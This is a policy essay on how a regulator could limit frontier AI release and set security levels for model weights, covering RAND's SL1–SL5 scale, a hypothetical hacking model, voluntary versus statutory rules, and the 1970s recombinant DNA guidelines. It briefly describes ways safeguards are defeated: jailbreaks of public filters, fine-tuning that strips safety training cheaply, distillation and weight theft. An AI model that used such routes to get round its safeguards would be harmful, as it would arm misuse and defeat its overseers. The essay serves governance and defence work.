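# Limiting the release and setting the security of powerful AI through a regulator: from voluntary rules to national law

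## What a regulator would limit: how widely a model is released and how well it is guarded

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. To reduce the danger from them, a regulator could limit how widely a company may release a model and set how well the company must guard it against theft and misuse. For now, companies mostly decide both themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc, with governments trying to regain some control. Governments could start with voluntary rules, which bind only the companies that agree to them, and later write those rules into national law. Whether this is sensible depends a good deal on what the rules would limit.

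A model is, for practical purposes, its weights: the billions of numbers that training produces. Making them is expensive. RAND (2024), the research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplies much of the vocabulary in this area, cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Using them is cheap. RAND's estimate was under half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words of text. Whoever copies the file can skip the expensive part and run the model with no filter and nobody watching. (The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but RAND's team thought a thief might infer it from the weights.)

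How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, who the developer lets use it, and who could steal it. A model that can only write poetry is harmless whoever has it, but one that can break into hospital networks is a modest worry while vetted security engineers use it under supervision, and a serious one once a criminal gang has a copy. A model's degree of deployment describes who may use it, and its security level describes how capable a thief would have to be to steal it.

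### The ladder of deployment

Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2023 that release is a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises her scale as running from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and cloud access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer trading control for openness at each point. Five steps are enough for a regulator's purposes.

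The narrowest form of release is internal deployment, where only the company's own staff and systems can use the model. The company can log every request and switch the model off at will, but no outsider observes how it is used. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on security at AI companies, argues that the most dangerous models are probably in this group, including versions without safeguards, versions deliberately trained to misbehave for research, and models with access to the company's own training systems. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that once models can automate AI research, developers will get more value from running them internally than from selling access. This may lead companies to keep more models internal. A regulator that limited only release would have little control over such a company.

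The next option is trusted-partner access, in which the company gives accounts to organisations it has picked, such as firms that maintain widely used software. It knows who they are, keeps logs and can close an account. The weakness is that partners and suppliers can let other people reach the system. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, on the day its limited release began.

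With a filtered public service, such as a chat website, anyone can sign up, and software screens the requests and the answers. The developer can still watch for abuse, slow a user down, fix a filter or shut the service down. But it no longer knows much about who is typing, so it relies mainly on the filters to prevent misuse, and they don't always work. People got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank.

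A programming interface (API) lets customers' own software send requests to the model. The developer sees the requests and can revoke a customer's key, but may never identify the customer's users. Some interfaces also let customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped a closed model's safeguards this way, though the developer can at least detect this and cut the customer off. An interface also allows distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers, and RAND counts this among the ways to steal a model. On-premises deployment goes somewhat further, letting another organisation run the model on its own machines. That organisation then holds a copy of the weights, and the developer's control depends on the organisation's security and its contract with the developer.

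Downloadable weights are the widest form of release. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do with a hosted model, which includes monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, spotting odd behaviour, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The safeguards inside the model are almost as easy to remove. Lermen and colleagues, whose experiment Toh and Jain review, undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that people will actually run.

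There is a real case for releasing weights openly, because it lets people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, audit it independently and avoid depending on a few suppliers. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. That conclusion still looks right for weak models, but it gets harder to defend as models become more capable, because developers cannot take weights back once they have released them.

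Solaiman's gradient covers what a developer releases, while Toh and Jain propose a scheme, run by public bodies, that covers who may obtain it. The scheme has three tiers. In the learning tier, open weights are fine. In the exploration tier, users register, and the rules tighten as capability rises. In the frontier tier, only vetted organisations may use the model, through access that is logged and can be revoked. Four axes decide the tier: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field of use, and declared purpose together with the safety record. The highest reading on any axis wins, so a company can't get a dangerous model into the bottom tier by calling it educational. This rule is sensible, but it relies heavily on measurement, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus in the field on how to manage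 these risks. The scheme also doesn't measure how well the developer guards the weights, so a frontier-tier model could satisfy it even if its weights were easy to steal.

### Five levels of security

RAND's team interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time, money and prior access. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one of those classes. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL2. The budgets in the table are attackers' budgets for a single operation.

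| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | A capable professional working opportunistically: several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed store, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A criminal group of about ten experts: several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
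| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency: about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, processors that keep the weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states: about 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical verification of key hardware |

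RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will get through some of them.

The limit on outgoing data is the security measure most specific to AI. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. As an illustration, if a machine's only outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about eleven and a half days to leave, which gives someone time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about the limit. Some thought it was an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought it was both ineffective and ruinous to that work.

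Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company can encrypt everything and still lose the model through a forgotten second copy or a bribed engineer. A regulator therefore can't judge a company by adding up its measures, which makes RAND's security levels awkward to use as law. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

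Two later pieces of work build on the scale without replacing it. One is a first draft of a standard for SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It puts training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights are kept in sealed zones, each inside a single building, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. The aim is for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Questions the draft leaves open include whether private employers can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, and whether training spread over several sites could continue at all.

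*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the other addition, extending RAND's framework to the techniques behind a model, which an engineer can disclose in conversation. It keeps the five attacker classes, renames the original scale "weight security levels", and adds five "insight security levels". Its reason is that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who has the techniques, along with enough computers and talent, can build the next model instead of only having a copy of the current one.

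*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers broadly at SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, restricts which programs may run and caps outgoing data, though it does this in network software rather than in hardware, as SL4 requires. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a lower personal estimate, that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and said that nobody states the level publicly. Both assessments are outsiders' guesses. A company at "about SL3" should not expect to keep out a determined state.

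Even an accurate rating would become outdated, because RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and attackers improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. If AI tools let an attacker with $10,000 do what used to take $1 million, the security measures that met SL3 in 2024 no longer meet it.

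### One model on the grid

Picklock is a hypothetical model that finds unknown flaws in common software and writes working attacks on them. For each combination of deployment and security level, the table lists the people who could use Picklock for attacks, other than those the developer meant to help.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Criminal groups, insiders and states, by theft | States, by theft | A state's top-priority operation, by theft |
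| Trusted partners | The same thieves; intruders in a partner's account | States; intruders in a partner's account | A top-priority operation; intruders in a partner's account |
| Filtered public service | The same thieves; users who beat the filters | States; users who beat the filters | A top-priority operation; users who beat the filters |
| Programming interface | The same thieves; customers who beat the filters in bulk | States; customers who beat the filters in bulk | A top-priority operation; customers who beat the filters in bulk |
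| Downloadable weights | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

Suppose the developer offers Picklock to the public and guards it at SL2, and a regulator orders the company to restrict it to forty trusted partners. The order moves Picklock up the table but leaves it in the left-hand column, where ten professional criminals with a few months and a million dollars can still steal the file. Their copy would be more dangerous than the public version, because it has no filter, no log and no account that anyone can close. The order also takes Picklock away from most of the people who defend networks.

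If the regulator instead leaves the public service alone and requires SL4, more people use Picklock, and some of them beat the filters. The company catches some of those people and improves the filters, and the criminals can't get an unfiltered copy. That could well be safer for this model, but it depends on the filters being decent, and users beat ChatGPT's filters on the day it was released.

A thief can also move a model permanently to the bottom row of the table by posting its file online. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral. A model that survives one theft attempt may still be stolen in a later one. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds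 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

A limit on release is still useful when security is poor. It keeps out casual users who would never try to steal a model, and a state that steals one has reasons to keep it to itself. A better argument for the limit is that narrow deployment makes strong security possible. RAND's team thought it infeasible, with off-the-shelf tools, to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft SL5 standard likewise covers development, training and internal use on an isolated network. If Picklock had an SL5 column, only its top row would describe something anyone plans to build. A regulator who concludes that a model needs SL5 has therefore more or less decided that it can't be released to the public yet.

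### What a regulator can do, and what it can make stick

The tools run roughly from light to heavy.

- Disclosure: the company reports what a model can do, where it is in use and what protects it. This is cheap, and it reaches internal models that outsiders would otherwise never hear of, but it depends on honest reporting.
- Audit: an independent examiner checks the report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, finds that their safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.
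- A waiting period: the company gives notice and holds the model back for a fixed number of days while officials test it. If they do nothing, the release goes ahead.
- Pre-release approval: the company may not release until the regulator consents. Here a slow or understaffed office stops the release, whereas under a waiting period it lets the release through.
- Security inspection: officials test the locks. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, who also led RAND's 2024 study, wants US intelligence and military agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, with unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords, and to order quick repairs.
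- Recall: the regulator orders a model withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Such an order can work on any rung except the top one, because nobody can recall a file from the hard drives of strangers.

CFG would forbid some systems before anyone builds them, because a dangerous model can leak even if it is never released. The grid supports this concern. But before training, a regulator can measure little except the planned amount of computing, which Toh and Jain call a coarse guide whose link to capability changes as techniques improve.

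Any of these tools can come as advice or as law, and the wording can mislead readers about which it is. A research organisation or an agency can recommend that companies store the weights of any model with strong hacking ability at SL4, but a company that ignores the advice breaks no rule. A legislature can require the same thing, though enforcing it takes someone with the right to inspect, a test that separates SL4 from SL3, and a penalty large enough to matter. Nevo leaves open whether companies should adopt high security voluntarily, for a reward or under compulsion. Companies also write "require" into their own policies, as OpenAI does for extra safeguards on its most dangerous models during development, but OpenAI can change that requirement whenever it likes.

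A limit on release is also easier to enforce than a required level of security. A regulator can see whether a company has broken a ban on public release, but it cannot see from outside how well the company guards its model, and most internal use is also hidden. Even a security breach may go unnoticed, since RAND notes that most intrusions by the strongest attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. A law limiting release could therefore work from its first day, but a law setting a security level would be little more than a recommendation until the regulator had hired people who could test a company's defenses by breaking in.

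## The case for starting with voluntary rules, and the case against

A regulator could start with no legal power. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy and later helped develop the safety policies that AI companies adopt for themselves, imagined one called the International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA might be a private non-profit, a body created by treaty, or something in between. Its staff would track every project close to building very powerful AI, look at how each company tests and guards its models, and press the careless ones to improve. A non-profit IAIA could do this only with the companies' permission.

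Companies might agree because IAIA's endorsement would help them recruit staff and obtain computing power. The agency would rely mainly on informal legitimacy. It would employ good people and argue its recommendations well, and governments would come to follow them by default. The recommendations could gain force later if suppliers of computing power favoured the companies that IAIA endorsed, or if Congress authorised the president in advance to act on its advice.

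Suppose IAIA recommended that Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, be released only to trusted partners and that its developer guard it at SL4. At first the developer could ignore this. Once cloud companies favoured endorsed customers, ignoring it would put the developer at a disadvantage, and once Congress had acted, the government could order the developer to follow the same recommendation.

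To keep the scenario simple, Karnofsky made the strong assumption that both the agency and the leading company were competent and meant well. He also thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator. He wanted people first to work out how to monitor AI projects and to train staff to do it.

### Speed, and the missing penalty

The first argument for starting with voluntary rules is speed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that a company can publish a rule, find its flaws and publish a better one, while every change to a statute requires another political fight. An agency with the power to make rules is hard to abolish if it turns out badly. Waiting for the science could take decades. Nuclear engineers can quantify the risk of a reactor accident because they know which accident they are trying to prevent, but in 2024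 nobody could collect statistics on weapons built with the help of models that did not yet exist.

Several companies began this way. Google DeepMind described its 2024 framework as exploratory, OpenAI marked its own as "Beta", and Anthropic revised its policy after trying to apply it. But a company can weaken a voluntary rule as quickly as it can improve one. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to refine such policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He noted, however, that Anthropic could change its policy just by getting its board's approval and publishing the change, and he wanted effective independent oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

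Karnofsky thinks that even a weak rule changes behaviour. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he imagines a standard so loose that a company can pick a lenient auditor, or abandon the standard as long as it says so. Admitting this would still bring bad press and unhappy employees. It is plausible that this would deter a company when following the rule means a few weeks' delay, but much less plausible when it means losing billions of dollars in sales. Karnofsky more or less concedes this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on company policies, where he writes that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

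Courts might supply the penalty that voluntary rules lack. In a US negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks to the customs and standards of the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal force. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, once several AI companies guard their models at SL3 and stay in business, a competitor at SL1 will find it harder to claim that SL3 was too much to expect, even if it never signed up to the voluntary rules.

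Other researchers are less confident about the courts. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, think holding companies liable for reckless deployment would probably require new legislation. Courts also act only after harm has occurred. If thieves steal a model and use it for an attack two years later, the victims would first have to show where the model came from.

### Finding the thresholds, and who writes them

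A voluntary period also gives people time to learn which thresholds work. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", where the company delays its work until they are. In the main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical, biological or similar weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10 per cent.

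Y then covers both release and security. The company may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. They cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and count how many built the weapon. Instead, they can ask novices to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the model over a chat service, see where the novices need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

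The most common method in 2024 was even simpler. Testers asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does worse than a person working without AI would probably be little help in making weapons. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Some company policies therefore leave a buffer and require the safeguards once tests suggest that a model is getting close to being dangerous. People learn how wide the buffer should be through trial and error, so a legislature that fixed its width in 2024 would have been guessing.

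However, most of the people trying out voluntary rules work for the companies. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that Anthropic's policy let the company keep building as long as its own staff and trustees thought a catastrophe caused directly by the model was unlikely. The commenter thought that turning such a policy into law would be regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Companies can also gain from strict rules. In a study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) list the hope of bringing on tighter standards that raise rivals' costs as one possible motive. An AI company that already had SL4 might likewise welcome a law requiring it of start-ups.

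Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want thresholds from people without such ties. He suggests that government safety institutes and civil society groups publish thresholds that go further than the companies'. Outsiders can do that without anyone's permission, but until a law requires access, they need the developer's agreement to test whether a particular model crosses a threshold.

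### Companies that stay out

If a company follows a standard and still makes money, its competitors will find it hard to tell a legislature that compliance is impossible. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky hopes for a cascade in which a few leading companies sign up and those that refuse have more trouble attracting talent and customers. Auditors and test designers would then build careers around the standard. When the government decided to regulate, it would hire them and copy their methods, since governments generally prefer to adopt what already works.

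The obvious objection, which Karnofsky calls a serious risk, is that the standard slows down the companies that follow it and lets less cautious ones overtake them. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an escape clause, under which a company may stop following its commitments if someone outside them is close to building a more capable model. This protects the careful company's position, but it lets the least careful competitor decide how long everyone else's restraint lasts. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the problem was not imminent, because a small number of interested developers seemed likely to build the next generation of top models. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper, which would bring in more developers.

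Whether voluntary restraint lasts depends on how much a company gains by abandoning it while others hold back, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model like Picklock. Each can hold back, by releasing its model only to trusted partners and paying for SL4, or press on, by releasing it publicly with weaker security. The payoffs are yearly profits in millions of dollars. If both press on, criminals misuse both models and frightened customers leave, so both companies earn less than if both had held back.

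| | Both hold back | Both press on | Only one holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize for breaking ranks | 60 each | 40 each | It earns 20, the other 50 |
| Large prize | 60 each | 40 each | It earns 20, the other 80 |
| Large prize, 30 per cent chance of a law | 60 each | 10 each | It earns 20, the other 50 |

When the prize is small, Alder's choice depends on what it expects Birch to do. If Birch holds back, Alder earns 60 by holding back too and 50 by pressing on. If Birch presses on, Alder earns 20 by holding back and 40 by pressing on. Restraint therefore lasts only if both companies join and each trusts the other to stay. If Alder thinks Birch will hold back with probability p, Alder holds back when 60p + 20(1 − p) is greater than 50p + 40(1 − p), that is, when p is above two-thirds. An agency like IAIA could help even without legal power, because its inspectors could tell Alder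 what Birch was doing.

With the large prize, inspectors are not enough to stop Alder and Birch from pressing on. Alder earns 80 instead of 60 by pressing on if Birch doesn't, and 40 instead of 20 if Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so both press on and earn 40 each, though both would prefer the 60 each they would earn if neither did.

Now suppose that both companies see a 30 per cent chance that the legislature will require SL4, and that an unprepared company would then lose 100 by withdrawing its model while it caught up. The expected loss from pressing on is 30, more than the gain of 20, so both companies hold back even though no law exists yet. The threat has to be credible, because both would press on if they saw less than a 20 per cent chance of a law.

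Real companies face this choice repeatedly, which strengthens the case for voluntary rules. If Birch would respond to one betrayal by never holding back again, Alder does better to hold back, even with the large prize and no law, as long as it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But this assumes that the two will still be rivals next year. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about retaliation.

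A law works badly when it applies to only one of them. If Birch is abroad and beyond the legislature's reach, it goes ahead and earns 80. Alder still holds back, because that earns it 20 rather than 10, but it would have earned 40 with no threat of a law. Alder now has a reason to lobby against the law, and the public is still exposed to Birch's model.

### Whether restraint removes the pressure for law

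In the example, the companies hold back because a law may come, but doing so could also make the law less likely. In the economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the public must spend time and money to campaign for a law, so companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the law is no longer worth fighting for.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 10. If companies voluntarily do things worth 21, the law would add only 9, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 21 instead of the 20 it would have had after paying for the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off in this way, once the cost of influencing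 policy is included. But if the campaign cost 25, the companies could prevent it by doing things worth just 6. People who find it hard to organise would therefore get very little, which is a worry with AI because many of the possible victims live in other countries or don't know that they are at risk.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases as membership rose. This supports the idea that the threat works, although more members may also mean more customers who care about pollution. The threat also makes industry codes such as the chemical industry's hard to judge, because an improvement may come from the code or from fear of the law it was meant to prevent.

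Christiano, by contrast, expected voluntary policies to speed up legislation by giving lawmakers information about current practice, building up the necessary procedures and making it normal to think that serious precautions are needed. This was central to his case, and he wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He also said that he was no expert on the point and had relied partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience believed. In 2023, the evidence for his view was mostly informed opinion, though the evidence that voluntary action delays law comes from pollution rather than AI.

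Sometimes no law is on the way for voluntary rules to delay. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models government programmes that offer companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. It suggests that these programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Christiano likewise had mostly seen voluntary policies proposed where the likely alternative was less action. A voluntary rule has little downside and may do some good when the legislature is deadlocked, but companies' promises are a poor reason to drop a bill that is close to passing.

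A legislature can reduce the problem by passing a legal backstop at the start, a power to compel companies if the voluntary rule fails. It might let a regulator impose SL4 on any developer of a Picklock that hasn't reached it within eighteen months. The companies then couldn't remove the threat by behaving well for a year while the public lost interest. In the example, Alder and Birch would know that the chance of enforcement would stay above 20 per cent.

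### Starting with a law instead

Few people who promote voluntary rules think they will be enough permanently. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a research organisation that helped design the company policies, describes them as a first step and expects voluntary commitments to fall short. The disagreement is over whether there should be a voluntary stage at all and, if so, how long it should last.

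In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and a large group of co-authors argued for regulating frontier models by law. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung and Korinek welcome self-regulation but think it very unlikely to protect people sufficiently as models improve and competition grows. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is under pressure to sell it widely, with or without adequate safeguards. They want a new US federal body to set standards, collect information, punish violations and license the deployment, and possibly the development, of frontier models. For the riskiest models, the company would have to convince the regulator that the danger was acceptable. They reject requiring officials to prove that a model is unsafe before they can stop it, because the industry knows far more about its models than officials do.

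The weakness of early law is that nobody can say exactly what it should require. Anderljung and Korinek themselves note that GPT-3 had been widely available for nine months before researchers discovered that telling it to think step by step made it more capable. Tests fixed in a statute before then would have measured the model without this technique.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest a way to address this. The law would begin with broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies carry them out. The government would urgently build up its expertise, and the law would become more specific over time. Broad principles are harder to enforce than detailed rules and leave companies less certain of what to do, but they go out of date more slowly and are less likely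 to encourage box-ticking.

This proposal removes much of the speed advantage of voluntary rules. It is also close to what Karnofsky was recommending by December 2024. One of his options was a law that made companies publish risk policies with certain features, such as outside audits, and left the details to them. The main difference is that Schuett and colleagues want officials to be able to judge whether a company's practices are good enough. They assume that officials are better at this than at writing detailed rules. If that is wrong, an early law gives officials a lot of discretion they don't know how to use, and a voluntary period in which they can learn looks better.

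The case for waiting has weakened with time. In September 2024 Karnofsky gave an example timetable of one to two years of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible after about two years if the practices had matured. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks. A government that waits for consensus could wait a long time. It makes more sense to start by putting the general duties and the limits on release into law, since they are easier to enforce, and to keep the detailed security levels voluntary until someone can inspect them.

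### Routes from a voluntary rule to a binding one

A government can make a voluntary rule binding without the legislature passing a general AI law, by making compliance a condition of a subsidy. Anderljung and Korinek want governments to subsidise smaller developers, for instance with public computing power, so that regulation doesn't leave the market to a few large companies. The government could require SL2 from any developer that accepts the subsidy, and withdraw the subsidy if the developer breaks the condition. Losing it would matter to a start-up, but the condition wouldn't bind a company that never applied.

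Government procurement has more effect on large companies. A defence ministry could refuse to buy from any developer below SL3. But the developer can always give up the sale, and a contract that protects only the ministry's copy of the model does nothing to secure the more dangerous model the developer is using internally.

Legislators can also use liability to make a voluntary standard attractive. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the US nuclear industry must pay for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They suggest that a federal body certify AI companies that meet high standards and that certified companies have their liability capped, which would give companies a financial reason to volunteer for inspection. But the cap would limit compensation without limiting the damage, so if certification were too easy to get, the public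 would bear more of the risk for little extra safety.

A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international governance organisation for advanced AI and compares it with existing bodies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and financial crime. Such a body could in principle reach Birch as well as Alder. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks national interests, political incentives and timing make meaningful agreement in advance nearly impossible, and would rather prepare governments to react once very powerful AI is in use. Karnofsky suggests in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* that the United States could enforce standards abroad without a treaty, with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks. Such enforcement might work against a small country, but it could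 be more dangerous than the models if used against a rival with nuclear weapons.

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to pass a statute that adopts it. The legislature orders frontier developers to follow a document that engineers have already tested in practice, and adds inspectors and fines. It must also decide which edition counts. If the statute names the 2026 edition, companies know what to do, but attackers improve, and the measures listed for SL4 may no longer be enough in 2028. If the statute adopts the latest edition, the requirements can keep up, but the committee that revises the standard is in effect writing the law, and the companies may well have members on it. A regulator can deal with this by reviewing each new edition before it takes effect, if it employs people who understand the changes.

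## Genetic engineering: containment levels agreed by scientists

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. Safety rules followed, and within two years the US government had made them a condition of its research grants. Congress then tried to extend the rules to private companies and failed. The case is useful for AI because the rules set graded levels of protection, dealt with release separately, and came from a committee of experts that kept revising them.

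The experiments used recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes between species. Besides its main DNA, a bacterium carries small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts a loop open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from a fly or a frog, and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece whenever it divides. The bacterium usually gains one gene or less, on top of thousands of its own. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an official, stresses that the result is far from an even mix of the two species.

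Nobody knew how the new combinations would behave. *Trust in Science* lists the main worries as genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins, and sequences from viruses that can cause cancer. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, so people could imagine a laboratory worker carrying one of these genes home.

### From a letter to a condition of funding

Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to raise the matter publicly with the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and in July 1974 its members published the Berg letter. They asked scientists around the world to defer two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one as giving bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have, and the other as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids.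 For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the committee asked only for caution.

The halt was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. There was no penalty for breaking it, but it covered only a few experiments, and the same letter called for an international conference to decide what should happen next. Few companies had money at stake in 1974, so, in terms of the Alder and Birch example, there was little to gain by breaking ranks.

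The conference took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 people from 15 countries attended, along with reporters. The participants recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable precautions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* records the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

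Berg's committee had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time the day after Asilomar ended and adopted draft rules that December. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, presented the draft to a meeting of scientists and members of the public, sent the RAC a list of questions, and announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer, a biochemist who helped organise Asilomar, credited the guidelines to a year and a half of intensive work by the RAC.

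### The P scale and the EK scale

The guidelines measured containment in two ways. Physical containment, from P1 to P4, described the laboratory.

| Level | Laboratory | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches, which the public may enter | Daily cleaning of work surfaces; decontamination of waste |
| P2 | A similar room, but only people who know of the hazard may enter during the work | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that throws a lot of droplets into the air |
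| P3 | An area behind air locks or double doors | Air that flows inward; safety cabinets for all work in open vessels; gloves |
| P4 | A separate building or a sealed area within one | Airtight cabinets with glove ports; a shower at every exit; sterilisation of everything that leaves |

The containment scale drew on existing rules for handling disease-causing microbes. It had only four levels because nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify more. Laboratories now use a similar scale of biosafety levels, on which Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels.

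The biological containment levels, EK1 to EK3, applied to the organism itself. Talbot calls biological containment a major advance that came out of Asilomar. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, researchers had to alter the strain so that it would probably die outside the laboratory, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or making sunlight and bile acids kill it. They also had to send NIH data on its survival. EK3 required further proof from tests in animals and in the laboratory.

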